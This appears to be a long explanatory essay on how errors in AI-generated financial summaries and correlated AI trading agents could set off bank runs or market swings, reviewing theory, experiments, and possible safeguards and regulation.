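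Suppose a bank has 100 of deposits and holds 30 in cash and 70 in sound loans, which would fetch only 60% of their value in a hurried sale. There is no deposit insurance and, unlike a real bank, this one has no shareholders' money to absorb losses. Cash covers the first 30 of withdrawals. After that, the bank has to sell 1.67 of loans for every 1 it pays out, and the depositors who wait bear the loss. Selling all the loans raises 42, so the bank can pay out at most 72 in total.

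| Total withdrawn | Loans sold | Value left per 1 of remaining deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 16.7 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 0.73 |
| 60 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 72 | 70 | 0 |

Suppose all deposits are the same size, and a fifth of the depositors read a summary that wrongly reports heavy losses on the bank's loans. They all withdraw their money, and the bank pays them 20 in cash. It still has 10 in cash and 70 in loans to cover the remaining 80 in deposits. If the withdrawals stop there, nobody has lost anything.

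Whether they stop depends on what the other depositors expect. If more than one in eight of them also leave, the cash runs out and those who wait begin to lose money. A depositor who has read the bank's filing and knows that the summary is wrong may therefore still do better to withdraw. Suppose she will earn 2% interest if she stays and the bank survives. If everyone else runs, she gets nothing by staying but has a 72% chance of full repayment if she joins the queue. If calm and a full run are the only two possibilities, she does better to withdraw whenever she thinks the chance of a run is above about 2.7%.

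If the run does happen, depositors lose 28 between them. The loans were worth 70 all along, so the whole loss comes from selling them in a hurry. A false report can therefore make depositors lose money even when the bank's loans are good.

### What people know that others have seen

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, explain why a widely seen report can have more influence than it deserves. In their model, each person wants to act in line with the facts but also in line with everyone else. She has a private signal about the facts, which nobody else sees, and a public signal, which everyone sees and knows that everyone else has seen. The weight she puts on the public signal is:

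Weight on the public signal = α / (α + β(1 − r))

Here α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of her private one, and r, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about matching other people. If the two signals are equally precise, she gives the public one 50% of the weight when she cares only about the facts (r = 0), 67% when r is 0.5, and 83% when r is 0.8. The extra weight is reasonable, because the public signal is also her best guide to what others will do. But it means that she and everyone else also give more weight to any mistake in that signal.

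Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, confirm for a broader class of models that when people gain from acting alike, they respond more strongly to public information and their total activity varies more. Economists disagree more about Morris and Shin's further claim that better public information can leave people worse off. By their formula, this can happen only if private information is more than eight times as precise as public information. Svensson (2005), replying in *Social Value of Public Information*, argues that the model supports transparency. That dispute is about how much central banks should publish, and it doesn't affect the point about the weight people give to public information.

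A chatbot gives its answer privately, which makes an error hard to correct but also removes one of the main reasons to join a bank run, the expectation that other depositors will withdraw. Suppose a depositor asks a chatbot whether her bank is safe, and it wrongly reports heavy losses. She may withdraw her money if she believes the answer, but if she doubts it, she can ignore it. She couldn't safely ignore a front-page story, even one she doubted, because other depositors might believe it and withdraw.

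This protection may weaken as chatbots become more common. Morris and Shin point out that private signals can share a common error. In a two-person version of their model, both people know that their signals are related, and the signals have effects similar to those of public ones. A company treasurer who knows that other treasurers use the same assistant could likewise reason that, if it has told her the bank is in trouble, it has probably told them too. The more widely people know that everyone asks the same few chatbots, the closer the effect of a private answer comes to that of a public announcement.

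Some AI summaries are more public from the start. A person who sees a false alert in a phone's notification digest, or a false claim above ordinary search results, can guess that many others have seen it. Anyone can also make a private chatbot answer public by posting a screenshot, and the danger then no longer depends on how many people asked the chatbot.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is the best evidence of how fast depositors can now leave. They withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025), a Reuters report. American Banker's *Twitter helped kill Silicon Valley Bank. Are other banks at risk?* says that the depositors were mostly venture capitalists and startup founders, and that many announced on Twitter that they were pulling their money out. Such a message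 is more alarming than an opinion about the bank's accounts because readers learn what other depositors are doing.

*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) found that banks that people had tweeted about heavily before the run lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during it. The paper's June 2023 version had put the difference at 6.6 points. Deposit outflows in that quarter were also larger at banks that combined heavy Twitter exposure with the usual weaknesses, such as many uninsured deposits. During the run, a burst of attention on Twitter over four hours predicted further falls in a bank's shares. Attention made the weaknesses more dangerous, particularly when many people retweeted the messages, but negative wording did not. This fits Morris and Shin's argument that a signal has more effect when people know others have seen it.

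The tweets may only have reflected a run that was already happening, as Axios points out in *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023). Cookson and colleagues partly answer this objection by using banks' Twitter exposure from before the run, which the run can't have caused. But banks with a large Twitter following might also have customers who know one another and would have talked anyway.

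The SVB case is much weaker evidence about false reports. SVB was in trouble because rising interest rates had pushed down the value of its bonds, so the bad news that Twitter helped spread was true. A sound bank might have been able to refute a false story.

Evidence from other banks also suggests that the number of misled people matters less than how much money they control. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) cites research by Cipriani and colleagues, who used payments data to identify 22 banks with run-like outflows in March 2023. A small number of large depositors drove those runs, mostly at banks with weak balance sheets. In the example above, the fifth of deposits that left first could have belonged to half a dozen companies. Their finance staff are more likely than ordinary savers to read the filing, but if only a few of them relied on the same wrong summary,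 they could move as much money as thousands of households.

Rajan and Ruaño simulated bank runs using language models as depositors, in a network modelled on Twitter activity in March 2023. When depositors had more connections to one another, runs were more likely and faster, even though the bank's finances stayed the same. The risk of failure spreading to a second bank rose abruptly once about a tenth of the alarm passed between the two banks' depositors. Uninsured depositors withdrew much more than others. Rajan and Ruaño call the work a proof of concept and not a forecast, and the models in it act only as depositors and don't advise anyone.

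### Asking people about AI-made rumours

The most widely quoted test of whether AI-made rumours could start a run is a February 2025 British study by Say No to Disinfo, a research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm. They used AI to create false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that money in banks wasn't safe, and polled 500 people in the UK. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money after seeing such material, and 27.2% somewhat likely. ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated 'fake news' could harm banks* (2025) reports that roughly 80% said they were likely to share it.

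The firms then turned these answers into money:

1. They assumed that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw. This is two-thirds of the 608 one would expect if everyone who called themselves likely to move their money did so.
2. They multiplied 405 by the average British account balance of £8,267, which gives about £3.3 million.
3. They raised the figure to £10.7 million to allow for people sharing the material.
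4. From the price of adverts, they estimated that £10 of spending could move as much as £1 million.

The last figure, which made the headlines, is hard to believe. To move £1 million, about 121 people with average balances would have to withdraw everything, at an advertising cost of 8 pence each. Most people ignore most adverts, whereas the people polled saw the material and then answered a question about it. Saying you might move your savings is also much easier than moving them. Neither Reuters nor Tech Monitor mentions a comparison group that saw a harmless story, so we can't tell how many people would have given the same answer anyway.

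Another reason for doubt is that the average balance was far below the £85,000 that British deposit insurance covered at the time, so a typical person in the poll had little to lose by staying. The sponsors may not be neutral either. They concluded that banks should monitor social media and hire disinformation specialists, and firms in this field could benefit from that advice. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classed the study as a warning because it described no actual run caused by AI.

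Kazinnik ran a better-designed experiment for *Bank Run, Interrupted*. According to the online appendix, 1,200 Americans took part in March 2025. They imagined that some of their deposits were uninsured and that they had heard about a run on a local bank other than their own. They then saw a viral tweet telling people to get their money out. Kazinnik randomly divided them into eight groups, which saw different further messages or none. One group heard that a friend had withdrawn money from their bank, others read reassurances from the bank, the president or the Federal Reserve, and one saw a headline about the weather. Everyone then said whether they would withdraw their money.

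She used the answers to check a language model playing depositors, and tried many more messages on the model. The intention to withdraw fell substantially when the bank sent direct, personal messages with strong reassurance and explicit statements about its survival. However, every group saw the tweet, so the experiment measures what calms people after a rumour, not how many people the rumour alarmed. The withdrawals were also hypothetical, as in the British poll.

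Two participants gave reasons that didn't depend on whether the tweet was true. One, who chose to withdraw, wrote that "rumors become reality when enough people panic", which is close to Diamond and Dybvig's theory in everyday language. The other stayed because the government almost always covers even uninsured deposits.

### When the investors are machines

The depositors discussed so far have been people, perhaps with bad advice from a chatbot. If they let AI agents move their money, the agents' own reasoning about other depositors starts to matter. In *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested this with a game about an investment fund. All the investors in the game decide at once and each has to guess what the others will do, whereas the herding experiments with trading agents tested whether models copy earlier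 trades.

The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose to redeem (take their money out now) or stay. Anyone who redeems gets 1. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay each of them, and those who stay share the cost. Their payoff is:

Payoff from staying = (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

W is the number of investors who redeem, and θ (theta) is the strength of the fund's investments, on a scale from 0 to 1. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.77. Between those values, the better choice depends on how many others redeem. When θ is 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do.

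Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor. The first, called Q-learners, start with no information about the game and learn by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. The second are copies of DeepSeek's R1 language model, which read a description of the game and reason about it. The researchers gave the copies identical instructions but queried each one separately.

| What investors face | Q-learners | Language model |
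|---|---|---|
| Known strength, certain return | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Some redeem and some stay in the middle range |
| Known strength, but the fund may pay nothing | Redeem far too often | Hardly changes |
| Slightly inaccurate private estimates of strength | Close to the theory | Close to the theory |
| Less accurate private estimates | Redeem somewhat too often | Close to the theory |

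Q-learners do worst when the fund can fail. In that version, θ is the chance that the fund pays 2 per share before the cost of redemptions, and otherwise it pays nothing. The average return is the same as before, so the choice shouldn't change. But a Q-learner keeps a running estimate of what staying is worth, and each failure cuts the estimate by a tenth. When θ is 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. Five failures in a row push the estimate from 1.6 to below 1, and the investor starts to redeem. The chance of five in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but over thousands of rounds it will probably happen. The investor then rarely tries staying again, so its estimate is rarely corrected. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and avoids even cold stoves. In the simulations, it led Q-learners to redeem even where staying was always the better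 choice.

The language model avoided this problem by calculating the average return, but its copies disagreed in the middle range. Some stayed because they predicted that everyone would see that staying was best for all. Others redeemed because they predicted caution, treated the other investors' choices as coin tosses, or planned for the worst case. The disagreement disappeared when each copy got its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength. All of them then assumed that the others would redeem below some cutoff, and worked out the same rule.

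For bank runs, the Q-learners are more worrying, since they can learn to run on a sound institution. The language model's results are more reassuring, but they depend on each copy having received either the fund's true strength or an independent estimate close to it. If one summariser gave all 30 copies a strength of 0.4 for a fund whose true strength was 0.9, redeeming would look best whatever the others did, and the experiment suggests that all 30 would redeem. The copies' disagreement in doubtful cases offers some protection, but not against a large shared error.

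Fewer copies redeemed when Anand and colleagues removed all mention of a fund and money from the instructions. They suggest that financial language may bring out caution that models learn in training.

The researchers say their findings also apply to bank runs, but a bank is more fragile than the fund in their main version, which can always pay everyone who redeems. In a variation where the fund could run out of money, the Q-learners redeemed even more. The researchers tested only one language model and never mixed it with Q-learners or people.

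### Insurance and central bank lending

Deposit insurance guarantees that the government will repay depositors whatever happens, so they have no reason to worry about others withdrawing. A false summary therefore can't frighten them into withdrawing by making them expect a run. Diamond and Dybvig show that in the simplest version of their model the guarantee costs nothing, because it prevents the run that would require a payout. They argue that governments are better placed than private companies to provide this guarantee, because a government can raise taxes to pay depositors, while a private insurer has only its reserves.

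Most countries insure deposits only up to a limit. In the example, if 75 of the 100 are insured and stay, at most 25 can leave, and the bank's cash covers them. If only 60 are insured, the other 40 can leave and force the bank to sell loans at a loss, so each uninsured depositor again has a reason to leave first. A summary is therefore unlikely to start a run on a sound bank with mostly insured deposits. SVB was close to the opposite case, because many of its clients had deposits above the insurance limit and tried to leave at once.

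Dybvig told the Olin Blog (2017) that complete deposit insurance would be better than the limited American kind. The Q-learner results give this some support. When Anand and colleagues let investors who stayed recover 0.75 after a failure instead of nothing, the learners became much less likely to redeem. But the researchers expect the bias to return eventually if recovery is still below 1. The usual argument against complete insurance is that banks can take more risks when depositors have no reason to watch them. Diamond and Dybvig accept that insurance would probably also need regulation.

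A central bank can lend to a bank so that it doesn't have to sell its loans in a hurry. In the example, a central bank that lent 90% of the loans' value would provide 63, and the bank could pay out 93 instead of 72. But central banks usually decide case by case, and depositors may doubt that help will come. Diamond and Dybvig point out that this doubt can cause a run, and that a promise to rescue every bank would encourage all of them to gamble. They therefore consider lending less credible than deposit insurance when a bank's assets are risky. Officials also have to judge whether the bank is sound before its cash runs out, and in a run as fast as SVB's they might have only a few hours to establish that a summary was false.

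Both protections depend on assumptions about depositors that the experiments don't settle. If the British poll is even partly right, some people would move insured savings, perhaps because they don't know about the insurance or fear a delay in getting their money. No published experiment appears to have given real depositors, insured and uninsured, a wrong AI summary of their bank's accounts and recorded what they did with their own money. It also seems that no one has asked people who got bad news from a chatbot how many others they thought had received the same answer. In the example, whether withdrawals stop at 20 could depend on that guess.

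## Which safeguards would work

Using more models would reduce the risk less than it seems to, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Most people suggest this remedy first, reasoning that a document that misleads one model would then harm only that model's users. *The Self Driving Portfolio* recommends that investment firms draw their AI agents from several model families, and regulators worried about a few dominant providers have a similar idea. Even with many different models, traders can still place most of their orders through one of them.

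### Installed and active diversity

In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) distinguish installed diversity, the mix of models that traders have, from active diversity, the mix whose decisions become orders at a given moment. Active diversity can change with the wording of the news.

The researchers simulated markets with 15 trading agents, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Each agent had some cash, up to five shares and a goal such as steady income, and could buy, sell or hold in every round. The company then announced that it was cutting a fifth of its staff. They ran 30 matched markets with each of two versions of this news. The factual version reported the savings, the loss of a development team and the weak sales. The explanatory version added consequences and described how some traders were reacting.

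| | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the agents | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Agents that traded, factual text | 18.0% | 48.0% | 14.0% |
| Agents that traded, explanatory text | 15.3% | 40.0% | 74.7% |
| Share of orders, factual text | 22.5% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Share of orders, explanatory text | 11.8% | 30.8% | 57.4% |
| Buys minus sells, factual text | −13 | −62 | +21 |
| Buys minus sells, explanatory text | −15 | −42 | +112 |

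A family's share of orders equals its share of agents multiplied by how often its agents trade relative to the average agent. Installed and active diversity therefore match only if agents in every family trade equally often. A rewording that made every agent trade twice as often would double the number of orders without changing each family's share.

In this case the rewording mostly affected Mistral. In both versions, all of Mistral's orders were buys and most of Qwen's were sells. As more Mistral agents joined in, the market swung from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells.

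The balance of orders can also stay nearly the same when individual models' shares of the orders change. In a second experiment, a company announced that it would issue new stock. Qwen's share of the orders was 48 percentage points higher with the original text than with a plainer version, and Llama's was 61 points lower. These changes offset each other, so sells outnumbered buys by 29 with one text and by 26 with the other.

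Li and Bandyopadhyay then ran a larger study and fixed its main test in advance. It used six new events, including a customer contract, a patent licence and the sale of a division. Both versions of each announcement contained the same three factual sentences. One version added two more, which called one of the facts favourable and another unfavourable. The researchers ran 18,000 markets, then another 18,000 with independently worded texts.

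The added sentences changed the mix of active models in both sets. The threshold for significance was 20, and the scores were 6.3 × 10²⁵ and 6.7 × 10⁴⁰. These scores show that the change was not chance, but they don't measure its size. On average, the rewording moved 21% of orders from one family to another in the first set and 14% in the second. The same families gained under both wordings in only three of the six events, so nobody could have predicted from the first set which models would dominate in the second.

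Net buying also fell in all six events with both sets of texts. In the first set, agents had bought about six more shares per market than they sold, and the two added opinions cut this to roughly zero.

Summarisers reword everything, so if many trading agents read the news through the same one, its tendency to add a balanced comment could change which agents trade, even if every summary were accurate.

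The study's main limit is that its simulated shares had no true value, so it can't show whether the changes made prices more or less accurate. Prices could even become more accurate if the models that best understand an announcement are the ones that trade on it. The study also tested only three small, open models, much weaker than today's best. Its opinionated texts were longer, and it included no neutral text of the same length for comparison.

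The results also support using a variety of models, which made one-sided markets much rarer. When Li and Bandyopadhyay filled the market with 15 Mistral agents and announced the share issue in its original wording, every order over the next three rounds was a buy, in all 30 markets. With 15 Qwen agents, every order was a sell. When they mixed models, all the orders went the same way in only four of 30 markets.

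### When one good model beats three

A variety of models can still be worse than one very good model. By the variance formula in the first section, three equally used models with unrelated errors have a combined error variance one third that of each model, so a single shared model would need an error variance that low to match them. But Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 between different companies' models when they rated CVs. At that level, a single model needs an error variance only 23% lower than that of each of the three to do as well as they do together. A rule that forced people onto weaker models for the sake of variety could easily do more harm than good.

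Extra models also help less if they learned from the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a single dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on why the models fail. Some errors come from chance in the training process, and retraining with fresh randomness can produce a model that gets the case right. But every model trained on the same data will share the errors caused by gaps in that data.

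Suppose one filing in a thousand is of an unusual kind. A training set of 1,000 filings has a 37% chance of containing none. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 filings, and training more models on the same 1,000 doesn't lower it. The paper's theory covers simple yes-or-no classifiers, but language models from rival companies presumably learn from many of the same public documents.

### Mixing in fixed rules

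*The Self Driving Portfolio* also suggests combining language models with fixed, rule-based methods, because a formula that doesn't read text can't misread it. In the paper's own system, language models estimate what each kind of asset is likely to earn, and mostly conventional formulas then build the portfolios.

Requiring the model that sets the expected return to stay within the range produced by several standard methods would limit the damage from a misreading. For large American companies, that range was 4.0% to 12.5% a year, and the model's estimate was 6.8%. Misreading the news could still have led to a poor estimate within that range. Some of the portfolio methods, such as putting equal amounts into everything, also ignore expected returns.

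Another agent in the system is assigned to disagree by building the portfolio that differs most from all the others, subject to a minimum standard of performance. Eighteen agents voted its proposal the worst, but it still received 2.7% of the final mix. This is an easy way to preserve some disagreement inside a firm, though the paper presents one illustrative run and doesn't test whether the design prevents shared errors.

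Fixed rules can also create systemic risk, because many firms can use the same ones. In Kohli's simulation, market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut holdings when volatility rose, not from clients' shared opinions. Portfolio insurance, which some blame for the 1987 crash, was also a fixed rule. Adding rules to language models reduces the risk of a shared misreading, but it can increase the risk that everyone sells at the same price.

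### What providers and publishers can do

Companies that supply AI summaries can withhold them for breaking news, which is probably the easiest safeguard to adopt. Google does this for many breaking stories, and said in 2024 that it aims not to show AI Overviews for hard news topics. Assistants in the EBU and BBC study did badly on fast-changing stories. The false rally of 7 April 2025 lasted less than an hour, so a one-hour pause in AI answers would have covered all of it. Readers still get ordinary search results, with several publishers' accounts side by side.

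Refusing to answer works only if the provider recognises that a story is breaking. Roadzen's quarterly results would hardly have counted as breaking news, nor would a question about a bank's last annual report. Readers can also turn to a chatbot that does answer, so a provider that stays silent may lose users. Each provider therefore has a reason to answer, just as each firm in the hiring model had a reason to adopt the algorithm. Silence can also mislead worried depositors, who might think a bank was in trouble if a chatbot discussed every bank but that one.

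Links to the source help readers who are willing to check. The Reuters Institute's figures suggest that a bit under half of people who use chatbots for news regularly click through. More might check if the summary showed the exact sentence behind each claim, because checking would take seconds instead of minutes. In the earlier example of the bank that sold $2 billion of loans, the reader would see the word "sold" beside the supposed loss. But a quotation can't reveal what the summary left out, like the footnote about a lender's withdrawal. It would not have exposed the Roadzen error either, because the false forecasts were never in the company's filing.

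A further possibility is to send a correction to everyone who saw an error. A newspaper can't do this, since it doesn't know who read the article, but many chatbots save their users' conversations. The process could work like this:

1. The provider records which documents each answer drew on.
2. A company or a reader reports a misreading, and a person confirms it.
3. The provider searches saved conversations for answers with the same mistake.
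4. It marks those answers as wrong and alerts the people who received them.

No large provider appears to offer this for factual errors. It would miss people who had searched without signing in, and going through private conversations would raise objections. It also depends on how quickly the provider responds to complaints. Apple did not answer the BBC's December complaint until January.

Correcting everyone at once also has a risk. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that people quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it fail, so thousands of investors might reverse their trades within minutes. Reversing those trades would often be good because it would undo the error, but it would be less welcome if investors also stopped trusting the model's accurate answers about other companies.

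Corrections about banks need to be public. By Morris and Shin's reasoning, a depositor who privately learns that a report was false may still withdraw her money, because she doesn't know whether other depositors have heard. She can't learn that from a note in her own chat history, but if the bank's statement is on every front page, she knows that everyone else has seen it.

### Would a trading halt have helped?

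Circuit breakers are rules that halt trading when prices move beyond set limits. They don't require anyone to know what caused the move, which makes them attractive against errors that are hard to trace. American share markets have two main kinds, along with a milder restriction on short sellers, who sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less.

| Rule | What sets it off | What follows |
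|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | A 15-minute halt at 7% and at 13%, except late in the day. At 20%, trading ends for the day |
| Limits on a single share | The price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent five-minute average. The band is usually 5% for large companies, 10% for most others and 20% for shares priced between 75 cents and $3 | A five-minute pause |
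| Short-sale restriction | A share falls 10% below the previous day's close | Limits on short selling for the rest of that day and the next |

The market-wide rule did not apply to the false tariff headline of 7 April 2025, because the headline pushed prices up and the rule covers only falls. The fall after the denial did not trigger the rule either, because the rule measures from the previous day's close and the index never fell 7% below that.

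Most large companies' shares probably stayed within their own price bands as well, though some more volatile shares may have reached the limits of theirs. The bands move with a share's average price over the past five minutes, so they catch sudden jumps better than steady climbs. A share that rises steadily by 6% in ten minutes is never more than about 1.5% above that average.

A halt might have been too short anyway. A 15-minute halt that began when CNBC read out the headline would have ended about three minutes before the channel reported the denial.

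Roadzen's shares almost certainly didn't qualify for a trading pause. At $1.18 a share, the price band was 20%, so the price would have had to drop by about 24 cents within minutes. It fell by about 12 cents over the whole day. This 10.2% fall was just enough to trigger the short-sale restriction, but that would have helped little, because people who already owned the shares and had read that the company had missed its forecasts by half could still sell them freely.

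These rules suit events like the collapse of United Airlines' shares in 2008. Under today's limits, trading would have paused when the price had fallen 5% or 10%, but in 2008 it continued until the shares had lost three-quarters of their value. Repeated pauses could have kept the price from falling much further before the airline denied the story. Exchanges can also stop trading in a share while they wait for news, as Nasdaq eventually did with United, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

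Halts can encourage the rush they are meant to prevent, because investors who expect a halt try to sell before it begins. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they closed its markets early on two days. The American rules apply only during regular trading hours, but many companies publish results before the market opens or after it closes. They also don't cover bank deposits, which have no market price that could trigger a halt.

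### A switch for faulty models

In June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models cause a crash. She presented this as a research question, not a plan.

The FMSB example of the currency dealer shows why a market-wide limit might be useful, since each firm's own checks cover only that firm.

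A switch that stopped all trading would be an ordinary circuit breaker with a different trigger. A more selective switch would have to identify the faulty model, but an order doesn't show which model, if any, produced it. Li and Bandyopadhyay's results show that officials couldn't work this out from a list of the models that firms have installed, so firms would have to label each order with the model that produced it. Even then, a switch for AI trading wouldn't affect people who had read a wrong summary and placed their own orders.

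Turning off a popular model during a panic might also be dangerous. The evidence from ChatGPT outages is mildly reassuring, since He found that volatility was about 9% lower than usual during them. But those outages were accidental and mostly happened on ordinary days. Regulators who shut down a faulty model would also be announcing that everyone who had relied on it might be wrong.

Breeden also asked whether trading agents' goals could include public aims, such as financial stability. An agent with such a goal might avoid selling into a falling market, which would help if a false report had caused the fall. If the report was true, the agent's clients would lose money while other investors sold, and the market would have the kind of shared failure to react that Kedrosky's simulation produced.

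### Simulations and stress tests

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted stress tests designed specifically for AI. It also wanted the Treasury, by the end of 2026, to bring the major AI and cloud companies under the rules for critical third parties, which are outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system.

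Breeden (2026) rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to the committee dated 1 April. She wrote that the Bank was analysing AI scenarios to inform its stress tests, adding AI to its tests of firms' cyber defences and simulating how trading agents might herd. She said firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that would pose systemic risk, but the risks could grow quickly.

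The committee then directed its frustration at the Treasury. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) quotes the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, as saying the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" while the Treasury showed "apparent inertia". A Treasury minister said the government expected to make its first decisions on critical suppliers during 2026.

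The Bank of England has been active, but most of its work so far gathers information and doesn't yet restrain anyone. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) acknowledges this by asking whether regulators have the means to detect and contain the collective behaviour of AI models.

Simulations should help to show which safeguards would work. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an artificial market being built by the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and two centres of the Bank for International Settlements' innovation arm. In it, language models manage portfolios alongside simpler, rule-based managers. The team wants to learn how the models interpret information and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to BIS's *Project Logos* poster, the team will also explore ways to influence the models' behaviour, and plans to produce a working prototype and a report. The project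 was still under way in June 2026.

The usefulness of experiments with artificial managers will depend on what the managers read. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal and found that the models herded less than people, while Ross and colleagues gave all their traders the same false commentary and produced large errors. To test shared summaries, the most informative experiment would give every manager the same misread filing, then vary how many models they use, whether some managers read the original and how quickly a correction arrives.

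### Guidance and financial incentives

International guidance has moved further, though it is not binding. On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published for consultation *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It proposes 12 practices for financial institutions. According to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), the first four cover how a firm governs its use of AI, and the next six cover how it manages the risks, from development to daily use.

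The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB did not intend the practices as an international standard or design them for the risks of the most advanced models, though some would help with those risks too. The final version followed in October. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that it also has 12 practices, and *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) says the FSB uses it to call on banks to supervise AI agents more closely.

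Good management inside each bank should catch some misreadings before anyone acts on them. It helps less with the remaining errors, because a bank and its competitors could all follow the 12 practices, choose the best model on the market, and end up using the same one.

Cecchetti and colleagues proposed a broader set of measures to the European Systemic Risk Board. The measures include reviewing competition and consumer protection policy, adjusting banks' capital and liquidity requirements, strengthening circuit breakers, and giving supervisors more staff and better technology. Financial products that use AI would carry labels, and providers and users would bear some of the losses from the risks they take.

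Liquidity requirements work no matter what starts a run. In the earlier example, the bank had 30 in cash and could survive if one in eight of the depositors who had not read the false summary left. With 40 in cash, it could survive if one in four of them left. But it would then have 60 to lend instead of 70, every day, to guard against a run that may never happen.

Making providers share the losses is the most interesting of these ideas because it would give them a reason to consider the harm from so many people relying on the same summariser. Neither providers nor users have such a reason now. But a court would need to know how much damage a summary had done, and nobody can say how much of Roadzen's fall came from the false forecasts. Providers facing large and unpredictable claims might also stop answering questions about companies, including the many they answer well.

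### Measuring whether models fail together

Several of these measures would work better if supervisors knew how strongly models' errors correlate. They could measure this with the direct test described earlier, in which several models summarise the same filings. No supervisor appears to have published the results of such a test.

Auditors could leave aside the dispute about baselines that Jo and colleagues raised, because they would only need to count how often the models fail together. They would have to change the test documents regularly and keep them secret until the test, or providers could train their models to pass.

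Li and Bandyopadhyay argue that supervisors should measure diversity among the decisions that reach the market. Measuring concentration alone isn't enough. The usual index adds up the squares of each model family's share of orders, so it would be 0.33 for three equal families and 1 if all orders came from one. In the layoff experiment, the index was 0.44 with both texts. An auditor who looked only at that number would have missed that the largest family had changed from Qwen to Mistral and the market had switched from selling to buying.

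Auditors would therefore need to know which models influenced each order and whether it was to buy or sell. Firms that trade with AI agents could record this. It would be much harder to record when people read a chatbot's answer and then place an order by hand, since neither the broker nor the chatbot's provider sees both the answer and the order. For consumer summarisers, testing the models on the same documents is probably the best auditors can do.

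### Rules for the summarisers that the public uses

Most of the official measures above, including the FSB's practices, apply to financial firms. Britain's rules on critical third parties could reach an AI company, but only because of the services it supplies to regulated firms and market infrastructure. Breeden says the rules are meant to manage the risk that these services fail or are disrupted. A chatbot that runs normally but misreads a bank's accounts may not count as a failure, and an ordinary saver's conversation with it is not a service to a regulated firm.

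Some general laws apply to consumer products, but none is aimed at this problem. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to things like health, safety and fundamental rights. Its code of practice concentrates on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines to examine the risks their services create, which could include risks from AI answers in search results. It lists risks to elections and public health, among others, but does not mention financial markets.

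Laws against market manipulation don't fill the gap either, because they generally apply to people who knew, or should have known, that what they spread was false. A provider whose model makes a mistake about one filing among millions would usually not know about it.

The checks are therefore strongest where readers already have the most help. A bank's trading desk has risk limits, compliance staff and a supervisor, while a retail investor with a chatbot has only a disclaimer that it can make mistakes. This matters less if the investor's savings are small, but Roadzen's low trading volume suggests that a few dozen such investors can move a small company's share price.

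A modest first rule would require large providers to respond within hours when a company or public body reports that a summary misstates one of its documents. The organisation usually knows best what is true, and it has a strong reason to report errors quickly. But it also has a reason to complain about accurate summaries that are unflattering, so the provider would still need someone to check the summary against the document.
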